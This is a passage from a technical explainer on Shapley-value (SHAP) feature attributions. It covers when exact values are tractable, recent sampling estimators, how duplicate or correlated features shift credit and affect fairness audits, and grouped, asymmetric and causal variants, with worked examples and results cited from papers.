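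TabPFN ran on a GPU and the other methods on CPUs, so their times aren't directly comparable. For the random forest trained on the wine data, TabPFN's error was nearly twice that of the best method, although the paper calls its results slightly worse. The diabetes model was linear, and linear regression took two seconds and did almost as well as TabPFN. The best choice therefore depends on the model being explained, and a method of the same type as that model often does well.

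### Which models allow exact values

Computer scientists call a calculation tractable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. The SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. To get the SHAP values from averages, they compute the average n + 1 times, changing the features' probabilities each time. This gives a system of linear equations, and solving it yields the total value of all coalitions of each size, from which the SHAP values can be calculated.

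Exact values therefore take polynomial time to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees when the features are independent. They are #P-hard to compute for neural networks with sigmoid units, and for logistic regression when the output being explained is the predicted probability. Explaining the log odds of a logistic regression is easy because they are a linear function of the features.

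Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found a similar gap in models that add up a separate curve for each feature. With independent features and spline curves, exact SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time if the model outputs the sum itself. If it outputs only whether the sum exceeds a threshold, computing them is generally #P-hard.

Dependence between features can make the conditional version hard to compute even for the simplest model. Van den Broeck and colleagues considered a model that returns one feature unchanged, where every other feature is a noisy signal of that one and is otherwise unrelated to the rest. Computing the returned feature's conditional share is NP-hard, and the difficulty comes entirely from redundancy in the data. They also proved that the conditional version is #P-hard when the training table itself serves as the distribution,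 so no correction to path-dependent Tree SHAP could make it both exact and fast in general.

Conditional SHAP values for decision trees can be computed in polynomial time if the features form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, according to Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, showed that interventional and baseline values take polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and regression tree ensembles, even when the features depend on one another through a chain of hidden states. Conditional values are #P-hard to compute in that setting. For neural networks and for tree ensembles that vote on a class, even baseline values are hard to compute in general.

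### Better estimators, and what they can't correct

For models without a fast exact method, the best recent estimators build on Kernel SHAP. Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, fits the same regression to a different sample of coalitions. *RelShap* (2026) describes the method as first picking a coalition size, with all sizes about equally likely, and then picking a random coalition of that size. Kernel SHAP picks very small and very large coalitions more often. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives bounds under which a sample that grows like n log² n is enough for Leverage SHAP, compared with n log⁴ n for Kernel SHAP. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computed exact values for neural networks where this had not been feasible before, and used them to confirm that Leverage SHAP is more accurate.

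OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues propose, adds interactions to the regression. It samples coalitions in complementary pairs and fits boosted trees to their values, to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features. It then includes these in a weighted regression and calculates the Shapley values from the result. Fumagalli and colleagues compared it with ten other estimators, allowing about 100 coalition values per feature. Some of the mean squared errors were:

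| Data set (features) | Order sampling | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (14) | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
| Cancer (30) | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| NHANES health survey (79) | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Crime (101) | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

RegressionMSR, the strongest earlier method, also fits boosted trees to the coalition values and then corrects for the trees' errors. With 10,000 coalition values, OddSHAP's error was at least six times smaller than Leverage SHAP's on the data sets shown, and 62 times smaller on the cancer data. A method that ignores interactions among five or more features did better than OddSHAP on several tree models, but much worse on neural networks.

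Users can check for sampling error by rerunning an estimator with different random numbers. Chen, Covert and colleagues suggest that programs might stop sampling once further samples are very unlikely to change the feature ranking. This rule would fail for features with exactly equal shares, such as two interchangeable alternatives, because their estimated ranking depends on chance at any sample size.

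Better sampling can't correct errors in the coalition values. A poor model of the conditional distribution gives biased shares even if the program evaluates all 2ⁿ coalitions, and only better data or a better model will help. Sampling also doesn't affect the choice of value function, so for the two matching coins, Kernel SHAP and an accurate conditional estimator converge on different shares however long they run.

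## Duplicate features: which copy gets the credit, and how the totals move

In the earlier example, two fair coin flips always match, and their shares at (1, 1) must add up to 1/2. A model could return x₁, x₂, their average, x₁ OR x₂, or x₁ AND x₂, and no test on real data could tell these five functions apart.

| Function | Interventional shares | Conditional shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
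| x₂ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Only the interventional shares depend on the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where OR and AND differ. For OR, setting either coin to 1 guarantees an output of 1, so the first coin to join gets 1/2 and the second gets nothing. For AND, setting one coin to 1 leaves the average output at 1/2, so the first coin gets nothing and the second gets 1/2. Averaged over the two orders, each coin gets 1/4 for either function.

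With duplicates, then, interventional credit depends on which of several equivalent functions the training happened to find.

### How far apart the explanations can be

The same thing happens with near-duplicates. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) consider three features with mean 0, where the first two are slightly noisy readings of the same quantity. The models (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃ make almost the same predictions for every α between 0 and 1. The interventional shares of the first two features are (1 + α)x₁ and (1 − α)x₂, so they are about equal at α = 0 but become 2x₁ and 0 at α = 1. The conditional shares stay close to x₁ and x₂ for every α.

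Miroshnikov and colleagues worked at Discover, a US lender that has to explain its credit decisions, and were concerned about models that a company retrains periodically. They prove that two models with similar predictions on the data also have similar conditional shares. The root-mean-square difference between the shares, taken over all features together, never exceeds the root-mean-square difference between the predictions. Interventional shares have no such guarantee when features are strongly dependent.

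Interventional shares can be large even when the model's output is close to 0. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical and both average 0, the model 10(x₁ − x₂) outputs almost 0 for everyone. But for someone whose x₁ and x₂ equal 1, the shares are 10 and −10.

Another of their examples is a model that outputs zero on all real data. Suppose a program returns 1 only if a patient's height is 180 to 185 in the centimetre column and 60 to 62 in the inch column, and 0 otherwise. No real patient meets both conditions. If a tenth of patients fall into each range, a patient who is 182 cm tall gets a share of 0.05 for centimetres and −0.05 for inches. These shares correctly describe how the program responds to mismatched entries, but not how it behaves on any real patient.

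### What training does with copies

The function a training method finds depends partly on how the method penalises complexity. The Lasso, a form of linear regression, penalises the sum of the absolute weights. If two identical features need a total weight of 2, weights of 2 and 0 incur the same penalty as weights of 1 and 1, so the penalty does not favour splitting the weight. With near-copies, the Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others. The Elastic Net adds a penalty on the squared weights, which is 4 for the first choice and 2 for the second, so it favours splitting the weight.

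This difference matters in the drug-response study by Chen and colleagues, in which conditional Shapley values picked out more of the relevant genes than interventional ones, though both did better than chance. They used real gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random as causal, and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity levels plus random noise. They then trained a Lasso model, ranked the genes by mean absolute Shapley value, and counted how many causal genes appeared by each position in the ranking.

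The interventional ranking probably did worse because the Lasso had dropped some causal genes in favour of correlated ones. A dropped gene has a weight of zero, so its interventional Shapley value is also zero, however much the gene matters biologically. That would also explain why the ranking improved when Chen and colleagues switched to an Elastic Net. The value function stayed the same, so the change in credit came from the model.

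Randomness in training can also decide which copy gets the credit. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 models on a standard breast cancer data set with XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. Two of the features, the "worst perimeter" and "worst area" of the cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. The order of these two features by mean absolute SHAP value differed in 48% of pairwise comparisons between models.

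Some of this instability came from the experiment's design, because each random seed also changed which patients were in the training and test data. With that design, 37% of all feature pairs switched order in more than a tenth of comparisons, compared with 23% when every seed used the same data. Without random subsampling of rows and columns, XGBoost produced the same ranking every time, so the flips require randomness as well as correlated features.

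Two features must also be similarly important for their order to change. In data on 32,581 LendingClub loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order changed in at most a negligible share of comparisons because age mattered about three times as much.

Gradient boosting favours one copy because it builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors that remain. Once the early trees have used one copy, the other adds little. Under simplifying assumptions, Caraker and colleagues derive that the favoured copy gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the other, where ρ is the correlation between them, or about 5.3 times when ρ is 0.9. They measured a much smaller imbalance, with single-split trees using the favoured feature about twice as often as the other and trees of depth three only 1.3 times as often. Random forests train their trees independently,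 so the imbalance should shrink as trees are added.

The paper's main theorem is that if two models rank the same two features in opposite orders, no single ranking without ties can match both models. The proof is four lines long and the conclusion nearly restates the premise, so the measurements are more informative than the theorem.

Caraker and colleagues also claim that conditional SHAP has the same problem. This is true of rankings, since a tiny change in the model can reverse the order of two nearly equal shares. But the claim is misleading about the shares themselves, because Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that shares barely move if the predictions barely move. Caraker and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the claim, because it used the SHAP package's interventional mode, a limitation they acknowledge.

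### Adding a copy to the explanation

Conditional shares don't depend on which equivalent function the training found, but they do depend on which columns count as players. Kumar and colleagues start with two features, A and B, and add a third, C, that always equals B. Write Δ(B, ∅) for what B adds to the empty coalition and Δ(B, A) for what it adds once A is present. Before C is added, B is first in half of the orders and second in the other half:

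old share of B = ½Δ(B, ∅) + ½Δ(B, A).

With three players there are six orders. If C comes before B, then B adds nothing, because C has already revealed its value. That leaves three orders. B comes first in two of them (B, A, C and B, C, A) and follows A in the third (A, B, C), so

new share of B = ⅓Δ(B, ∅) + ⅙Δ(B, A).

C gets the same share by symmetry. Together the copies get ⅔Δ(B, ∅) + ⅓Δ(B, A), which generally differs from B's old share. The difference is

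joint share − old share = ⅙[Δ(B, ∅) − Δ(B, A)].

Together, the copies gain credit if B is worth more alone than after A, and lose credit if B is worth more after A, because two copies have more chances than one to join before A.

To see the size of the effect, suppose A and B are independent, each equals 1 so rarely that the average output is close to 0, and both equal 1 in the explained input. The shares are then approximately as follows:

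| Model | B's old share | Joint share of B and C | B's new share | A's share, old and new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (A + B)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A OR B | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2, 1/3 |
| A AND B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2, 2/3 |

If the effects of A and B add, the copies of B divide its old share. If either feature is enough on its own, the copies together get more credit than B did, and A gets less. If both are needed, A gets more credit and the copies together get less than B did, although A has the same role in the model as before.

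Adding more copies moves the shares further in the same direction. With m copies of B, A comes before all of them in 1/(m + 1) of the orders. That fraction is A's share in the OR model and the copies' combined share in the AND model. Nine copies would together get 9/10 of the credit in the OR model and 1/10 in the AND model.

Interventional shares don't change when a column that the model doesn't read is added. If the model is retrained with the extra column, the shares depend on what it learns. For example, if B and C are copies, A AND (B OR C) has the same output on real data as A AND B AND C. But when the features are rare, the copies' joint interventional share is 1/3 under the first rule and 2/3 under the second.

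In a small experiment by Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), reported in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, totals also changed after retraining. They trained a neural network on two simulated features, then trained another after adding two redundant features (random linear combinations of the originals) and two pure-noise features. Adding up the second network's SHAP values did not recover the first network's values. They showed this only in plots for one data set, and because the noise features were added at the same time, the redundant ones may not explain the whole difference.

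In another experiment, Barr and colleagues correlated the two original features without adding redundant columns. SHAP values fell, mostly because the correlation had raised the average prediction, which left less to explain. When they used uncorrelated background data instead, the SHAP values returned almost to their earlier levels.

### What this means for fairness audits

Suppose B is a sensitive feature, such as gender, and C is an innocent-looking column that matches it exactly. Kumar and colleagues point out that two audits of the same function would produce different numbers depending on whether C is on the list of features. In the AND model above, the conditional share of B falls from 1/2 to 1/6 when the auditor includes C. An auditor who investigates any sensitive feature with more than a quarter of the credit would therefore investigate B only if C were left out. Adding the shares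 of B and C together only partly corrects the problem, because the sum is 1/3 rather than the original 1/2.

The results of an interventional audit don't depend on unused columns, but they do depend on which copy of a feature the model uses. If the model uses C and not its duplicate B, B gets zero credit, even though replacing C with B would leave every real decision unchanged.

*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) proves a related result about bias explanations, which estimate how much each feature contributes to differences in a model's output between groups of people. Two models with similar outputs on the data have similar conditional bias explanations. For interventional explanations, the guarantee also requires similar outputs on artificial inputs that combine values from different people.

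Caraker and colleagues argue that the result of an interventional audit of a single model can depend on chance. If a stand-in for a protected attribute is strongly correlated with a legitimate feature of about the same importance, each will rank higher in about half of training runs. But this variation is between training runs. Two auditors who compute exact shares for the same trained model with the same background data will get the same results, and those results will correctly describe that model.

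The difference matters for US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonuses, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, 43.2% would have received a different main reason from at least one of the models. The most common confusion was between salary and bonus, which affected 10.8%.

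They propose averaging SHAP values over many retrained models and reporting features as tied if their averages remain close. With averages over 25 models, features changed order less than 1% of the time on simulated data, but the breast cancer pair flipped about 30% of the time. The reported flip rate for 50-model averages was zero, but they had trained only 50 models for that test, so they probably had only one such average and nothing to compare it with.

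Such an average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. It is useful to a lender who wants reasons that won't change with the next update. But it may mislead an applicant whose loan was denied by one model, because that model might use only the bonus column while the average also credits salary.

### The 1/m rule and the malware experiment

When a model's output depends only on a quantity that m features all record, each feature's conditional share is 1/m of the total. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) prove this in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* Let D be the prediction minus the average prediction. Knowing any one of the features is enough to determine the output, so every non-empty coalition is worth D and the empty one is worth 0. As with m alternative features, the first to join gets all of D, and each is first equally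 often, so each gets D/m.

Here, though, the later features add nothing because of the data, and the model may use only one of them. The rule also holds if the model has other features, provided they are independent of the copies and their effects add to those of the copies. It fails when the copies interact with other features. In the AND model above, B's share was 1/2, and after B was duplicated, each copy got 1/6, whereas a 1/m rule would have given each 1/4.

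An imperfect copy's share can change sign when the data changes, even if the model doesn't. Suppose a malware detector uses only feature B, and R is an imperfect copy of B. R's conditional share is half the difference between the expected output given R's value and the average output. If the average output is 0.5 and files with this value of R average 0.8, R gets 0.15. In another collection of files with the same overall average, where files with that value of R average 0.2, R gets −0.15.

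Mohseni and colleagues tested the 1/m rule on EMBER-2018, a collection of features from Windows programs, using two kinds of gradient-boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost. They first added one exact copy of each of 20 features to a LightGBM detector. The total attribution of the original features fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, very close to the predicted 50%. The copies received 2.262, so the originals and copies together had 4.323, about 6% more than the originals had before.

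They then varied the number of added copies up to 100 in each group of features:

| Loss of attribution by the original features | LightGBM | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 44.6% | 37.9% |
| Median | 44.3% | 28.9% |

The LightGBM results settled between 40% and 50%. The XGBoost results were erratic, with some groups losing more than 80% and others gaining attribution.

The paper calls the detectors "fixed" and never mentions retraining them, but the results make sense only if they were retrained with the copies. Mohseni and colleagues attribute the LightGBM result to additional copies that "enter few or no splits", and the XGBoost result to how the program breaks ties between identical columns. A tree trained before the copies existed couldn't split on them, so Tree SHAP would give them zero. Exact conditional values for an unchanged model would have given each original and its copy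 identical shares, which the experiment did not find. "Fixed" therefore probably refers to the training settings, or to the detectors' accuracy, which stayed the same.

The experiment measured how two training programs spread their splits over identical columns, so it doesn't directly test the 1/m rule, which concerns conditional values for any given model. The 49.5% is close to the rule's prediction because LightGBM happened to use originals and copies about equally. With many copies, the rule would predict much larger losses, such as 90% for ten identical columns, but the LightGBM losses stayed below half. The experiment is still good evidence that adding redundant columns can substantially change SHAP values without making a detector more or less accurate.

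### Global rankings

Miroshnikov and colleagues warn that ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value can put informative features that depend on one another at the bottom, below less useful independent ones.

A small example shows how. Let s and w be independent features that are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model be 0.6s + 0.3w. With one column for each, their mean absolute SHAP values are 0.6 and 0.3, so s ranks first. If the data set has three copies of s, each gets a conditional share of 0.2 or −0.2, depending on its sign:

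| Column | Mean absolute SHAP value | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w | 0.3 | 1 |
| First copy of s | 0.2 | 2 (tied) |
| Second copy of s | 0.2 | 2 (tied) |
| Third copy of s | 0.2 | 2 (tied) |

The weaker signal now ranks first. Dropping every column below 0.25 would remove all three copies, which account for 80% of the variance in the model's output.

The interventional ranking is the same if the model gives each copy a weight of 0.2, as an Elastic Net would tend to do. If the model uses only one copy, that column gets 0.6 and ranks first, while the other two get zero. Spreading weight helped in the gene experiment, where the aim was to find every relevant gene, but it is a disadvantage when comparing the strength of different signals, because recording a signal several times lowers its rank.

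Adding the mean absolute values of the copies gives the correct 0.6 here, but only because the copies' shares always have the same sign. In the model 2x₁ − x₂, where both features have the same value of −1 or 1, the interventional shares are 2x₁ and −x₂. Their mean absolute values add to 3, although the output is always −1 or 1. Adding the shares for each input before taking the mean absolute value gives the correct total of 1. This still doesn't remove the shifts in credit between copies and other features that occur when they interact.

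### Does a duplicate get almost no credit?

Kumar and Singh (2026) expect a duplicate feature to get almost no credit rather than an equal share. In *The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)*, they propose a way to decide whether a company should buy a new data set. One of its scores averages the mean absolute SHAP values of the new features and divides the result by the largest value of any feature in the model. They say that a feature duplicating information the company already has "receives a near-zero Shapley value", so redundant data should score close to zero.

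Their own results contradict this. They tested five candidate data sets, using logistic regression to detect fraud in 284,807 credit card transactions. One candidate contained only features the company already had, yet it scored 0.257, the second-highest of the five. The only candidate that significantly improved the model scored 0.291.

The test may not have involved duplicate columns at all. The method trains on the union of the old and new features, and a union with features already in the set adds nothing. The model's accuracy also stayed exactly the same. In that case, the 0.257 simply measured the importance of the existing features. Either way, the score failed to identify the redundant data. (It was only a diagnostic, and the framework rejected this candidate because of a separate penalty for redundancy.)

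*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives a more general counterexample, in which the players are whole models instead of features. Two models always give the same response, and either one alone is worth as much as both. Each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, although neither adds anything unique by the paper's measure. The same calculation applies to two duplicate features under the conditional value function.

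A duplicate gets no credit in two situations. In the first, the explanation is interventional and the model doesn't read the duplicate. In the second, every coalition includes the original, so the duplicate can never join before it. Kumar and Singh also computed Shapley values of this second kind, with the candidate data sets as players and the company's existing features always included, and the fully redundant candidate got 0.0000. This calculation suits a company deciding what data to buy, because the company already has its existing data, but ordinary SHAP treats the original feature as a player that can be absent.

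By contrast, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that SHAP inflates the attributions of duplicated features. In the OR model above, the copies' joint share does rise, from 1/2 to 2/3, but each copy's own share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. In the AND model, the joint share falls too. So whether duplicating a feature raises or lowers its credit depends on how the feature interacts with others and on whether you count the copies separately or together.

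Sengupta and colleagues propose an axiom that would rule out such changes. As two features become identical, deleting one feature's entry from the explanation should give the same result as merging the two features before explaining the model. If the merged feature would get D, the remaining copy must also get D. Either entry could be the one deleted, so both copies must get D. Their shares then add up to 2D when there is only D to divide, so no rule can satisfy this axiom for both copies and keep efficiency.

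## Dividing credit by groups, causal order or proportion

A duplicate column can shift credit between other features even when the model's decisions stay the same. Researchers have tried to prevent this while still making the shares add up to the output. Some divide the credit among groups of features, then within each group. Others count only the orders that add causes before their effects, and still others give more weight to orders that add the least useful features last. These rules still average marginal contributions over orders, but with unequal weights.

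### Groups

The simplest approach treats a group of features as one player, so its features join or stay out together. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a coalition of groups as the value of all their features together. The Shapley formula then applies to groups as it did to single features. Grouping also reduces computation, since twenty features in five groups have 32 coalitions instead of about a million.

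A group's share can differ from the sum of its members' shares. In the beetle example, where long wings need the right temperature (A) and at least one of two mutations (B or C), the Shapley values were 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. If B and C count as one player, the pair and A each get 1/2, because the output needs both and removing either lowers it by the same amount. Adding B's and C's separate shares gives only 1/3, which doesn't reflect this equal effect. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) sets such sums aside as "trivial" because the calculation ignores the groups.

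The Owen value, which dates from 1977, goes on to divide each group's share among its members. For feature i, it is

ωᵢ = Σ over T, Σ over K of [|T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m!] × [|K|! (g − |K| − 1)! / g!] × [v(Q and K, with i) − v(Q and K)].

Here m is the number of groups and g is the number of features in i's group. T is any set of other groups, Q is all the features in those groups, and K is any set of other features in i's group. Both weights are Shapley weights, one for groups and one for features within a group. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the same rule more simply as the Shapley value restricted to orders in which each group's features appear consecutively.

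If B and C form a group, four of the six orders remain:

| Order of joining | Feature that completes the conditions |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A gets 1/2, and B and C get 1/4 each. The two excluded orders, B, A, C and C, A, B, both credited A.

Grouping also solves the problem Kumar and colleagues raised about copied features. Adding C, a copy of B, moved A's conditional share from 1/2 to 2/3 when the model needs both A and B, and to 1/3 when it needs only one of them. Grouping B with C returns A's share to 1/2 in both models, because A now joins before the whole group in half of the orders and after it in the other half, and joining after any number of copies adds as much as joining after one.

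Group totals also depend less on the choice of value function. If the groups are independent of one another, knowing every feature in one group gives no information about the others, so the conditional and interventional versions give each group the same total. The model 10(x₁ − x₂), with two nearly identical features, had interventional shares of 10 and −10 for an output near 0. As a group, the two features get a share near 0.

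The split inside a group still depends on the value function. For the two matching coins and a model that uses only the first, the group's total is 1/2 under either value function. The interventional Owen values are still 1/2 and 0, though, and the conditional ones are still 1/4 and 1/4. According to SHAP's documentation, its Owen values equal the ordinary Shapley values for linear models, so the 10 and −10 also reappear when the method divides the group's share.

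The Owen value does not satisfy symmetry. In the model A OR B OR C, all three features are interchangeable, but grouping B with C gives A 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Naudot and colleagues list efficiency and the null player axiom among the properties it keeps, and it is also additive for a fixed grouping. The method is meant to produce these unequal shares when B and C are two recordings of the same quantity, but if they are separate sensors, it is hard to see why A should get twice as much credit as either.

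### Choosing the groups

The choice of groups can matter more than the choice between Shapley and Owen values. These are the shares in the model that needs A and at least one of B and C:

| Grouping | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B with C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A with B | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A with C | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

With A and B in one group, C gets no credit, because A and B together are enough and C alone achieves nothing. B and C have identical roles in the model, so their scores differ only because of the grouping. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groupings, since each grouping defines a new game. They add that a group can score highly because its members work together or just because it contains several individually important features.

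The shap package can choose groups automatically. In SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, which uses housing data, a function clusters the columns into a tree, joining the most similar features first, and the explainers then use that tree. By default, the component that fills in absent features clusters the columns by correlation. Because the groups are nested, the restriction on orders applies at every level, which gives the Winter value. If every branching in the tree is two-way, ten features have 512 permitted orders, compared with 3,628,800 without the tree.

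A correlation tree can find duplicate features but not uncorrelated alternatives, such as smoke and heat. Grouping those requires knowing the alarm's logic. The tree also pairs some features even when none are related. If the model is A OR B OR C and the three features are independent, chance correlations in the sample determine which two are paired. Those two get 1/4 each, and the third gets 1/2.

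According to an older documentation page, SHAP's *Partition explainer*, the partition explainer often leaves credit undivided on a whole cluster of features when it runs out of model evaluations. This suits images, where a patch of neighbouring pixels is a natural unit, but can be undesirable for tables. The package's exact and permutation explainers can use the same tree, and they always divide the credit down to single features. With unlimited evaluations, all three give the same answer.

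### Causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object to symmetry itself. If one feature determines another, they argue, one might want to give the cause all the credit and the effect none, but symmetry requires an equal split. Their rule gives each order π a weight w(π), and the weights sum to 1:

φᵢ = Σ over orders π of w(π) × [v(features before i, with i) − v(features before i)].

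Giving equal weight to every order in which the features can join produces the Shapley value. To emphasise root causes, Frye and colleagues keep only the orders in which every known cause joins before its effects, and weight those equally. To emphasise immediate causes, they require every known cause to join after its effects. A single known causal relationship rules out some orders, so the user doesn't need a full causal account of the data.

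Any such weighting keeps efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, and gives up symmetry. (Frye and colleagues call these the only rules that satisfy the three. That needs a further condition, since weights of 2 and −1 on two orders would satisfy them too.)

They use the conditional value function, so the assumed direction of causation can have a large effect. For the earlier model 2x₁ + 3x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 and the input (1, 1), the shares are:

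| Causal assumption | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.45 | 2.55 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.2 | 4.8 |

The table shows why Frye and colleagues ask users to have an expert verify any causal knowledge before using it. The credit changes from row to row even though the model and the data stay the same.

One study applied asymmetric Shapley values to a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. It required age, sex, native country and race to be added before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equal to roughly 3% of the network's accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. This shows how income relates to sex in the data, but it isn't evidence that the network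 uses the sex column, because the shares are conditional.

The opposite order can test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues used two simulated sets of college admissions in which gender affected which department people applied to. In one set, men were also twice as likely as women to have an unrecorded referral, which improved their chances of admission. Department was added before gender, so gender got credit only for what it added once the department was known. Gender's share was zero in the set without referrals and positive in the set with them. Ordinary Shapley values for gender were non-zero in both sets, so they couldn't be used to tell the two apart.

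Another test used a network that detects seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. When earlier steps had to join first, the shares fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. Each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of a longer signal, so the early steps are not special, and reversing the order would presumably give the credit to the last steps instead. But the result shows that a short stretch is nearly enough to detect a seizure. Frye and colleagues confirmed this by training separate models on the first t steps, whose accuracies closely followed the running totals of the asymmetric shares.

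### Does a causal order undo the effect of a copy?

Kumar and colleagues say that if C is a copy of B and also its causal effect, asymmetric Shapley values give C nothing and leave A and B with the shares they had before. Only the claim about C is true if the permitted orders have equal weight, as in Frye and colleagues' standard rule. Three orders put B before C: A, B, C, then B, A, C, and B, C, A. A joins first in one of them and after B in two, so

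share of A = ⅓Δ(A, ∅) + ⅔Δ(A, B).

Before C was added, both weights were ½. The new share is exactly what A gets from the ordinary Shapley value with C as a player, so the causal order has not changed A's share at all. It has only moved C's credit to B:

| Model | Before the copy: A, B | Shapley value: A, B, C | Causes first: A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A AND B | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
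| A OR B | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 |

Other weights would restore the original shares. One can give the order A, B, C a weight of 1/2 and the other two orders 1/4 each, or combine the causal rule with groups. Keeping B and C together leaves only the orders A, B, C and B, C, A, so A joins first half the time. This calculation supports a broader objection from Kumar and colleagues, that the results depend heavily on how much the user knows about causes.

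### Changing the value function instead

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use causal knowledge without favouring any order. They keep equal weights and change the value function to

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] − E[f(X)].

Janzing and colleagues used the same notation to mean setting a program's inputs, whereas Heskes and colleagues use it to mean setting the features in the world, so that changing one also changes whatever it causes. For each order, they can split a feature's contribution into a direct effect, from putting its own value into the model, and an indirect effect, from the change it causes in absent features.

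Their main example is a model that uses only the second of two correlated features. With f = 3x₂, a correlation of 0.9 and the input (1, 1), the output is 3 above average. The unused first feature gets the following share, and the second gets the rest:

| How the features are related | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First causes second | 0 | 1.35 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
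| Second causes first | 0 | 1.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden common cause | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

Heskes and colleagues argue that the interventional column is too simple. For a model that predicts bike rentals from season and temperature, a 13°C day gets the same explanation in autumn and winter, although 13°C is warm for winter. They also object that the conditional columns credit the first feature even when a hidden common cause explains the correlation. In that case, changing the first feature would not change the second.

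They concede that the best answer for the first row depends on the context. The causal value of 1.35 is an average over two orders, one that sets the season before the temperature and one that sets it after. Combining asymmetric weights with the causal value function would give the season 2.7, which may better match people's tendency to credit the root cause in a chain of events.

Because the weights remain equal, causal Shapley values satisfy all four axioms for the game this value function defines. They also avoid a weakness of asymmetric values, which can change when a declared causal link has zero strength. For example, a network that computes XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent fair bits is 1. When the output is 1, each bit gets 1/4. If a user declares that the first bit comes causally before the second, but with an effect of zero strength, the asymmetric shares become 0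 and 1/2. The declared order also determines the shares in the alarm examples. If smoke must be added before heat and the baseline is all zeros, smoke gets all the credit in the OR alarm and none in the AND alarm. These shares distinguish the two alarms, but reversing the declared order would swap the shares of smoke and heat.

Causal Shapley values also restore the original shares in Kumar and colleagues' example if the model uses A and B, because setting the copy C doesn't affect its cause, B, which makes C a null player. If the model uses C instead of B, setting either B or C is enough to change C, and the shares in the AND model are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The method therefore requires knowing, or assuming, which features cause which, and the result still depends on which copy the model uses.

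### In proportion to what the model loses

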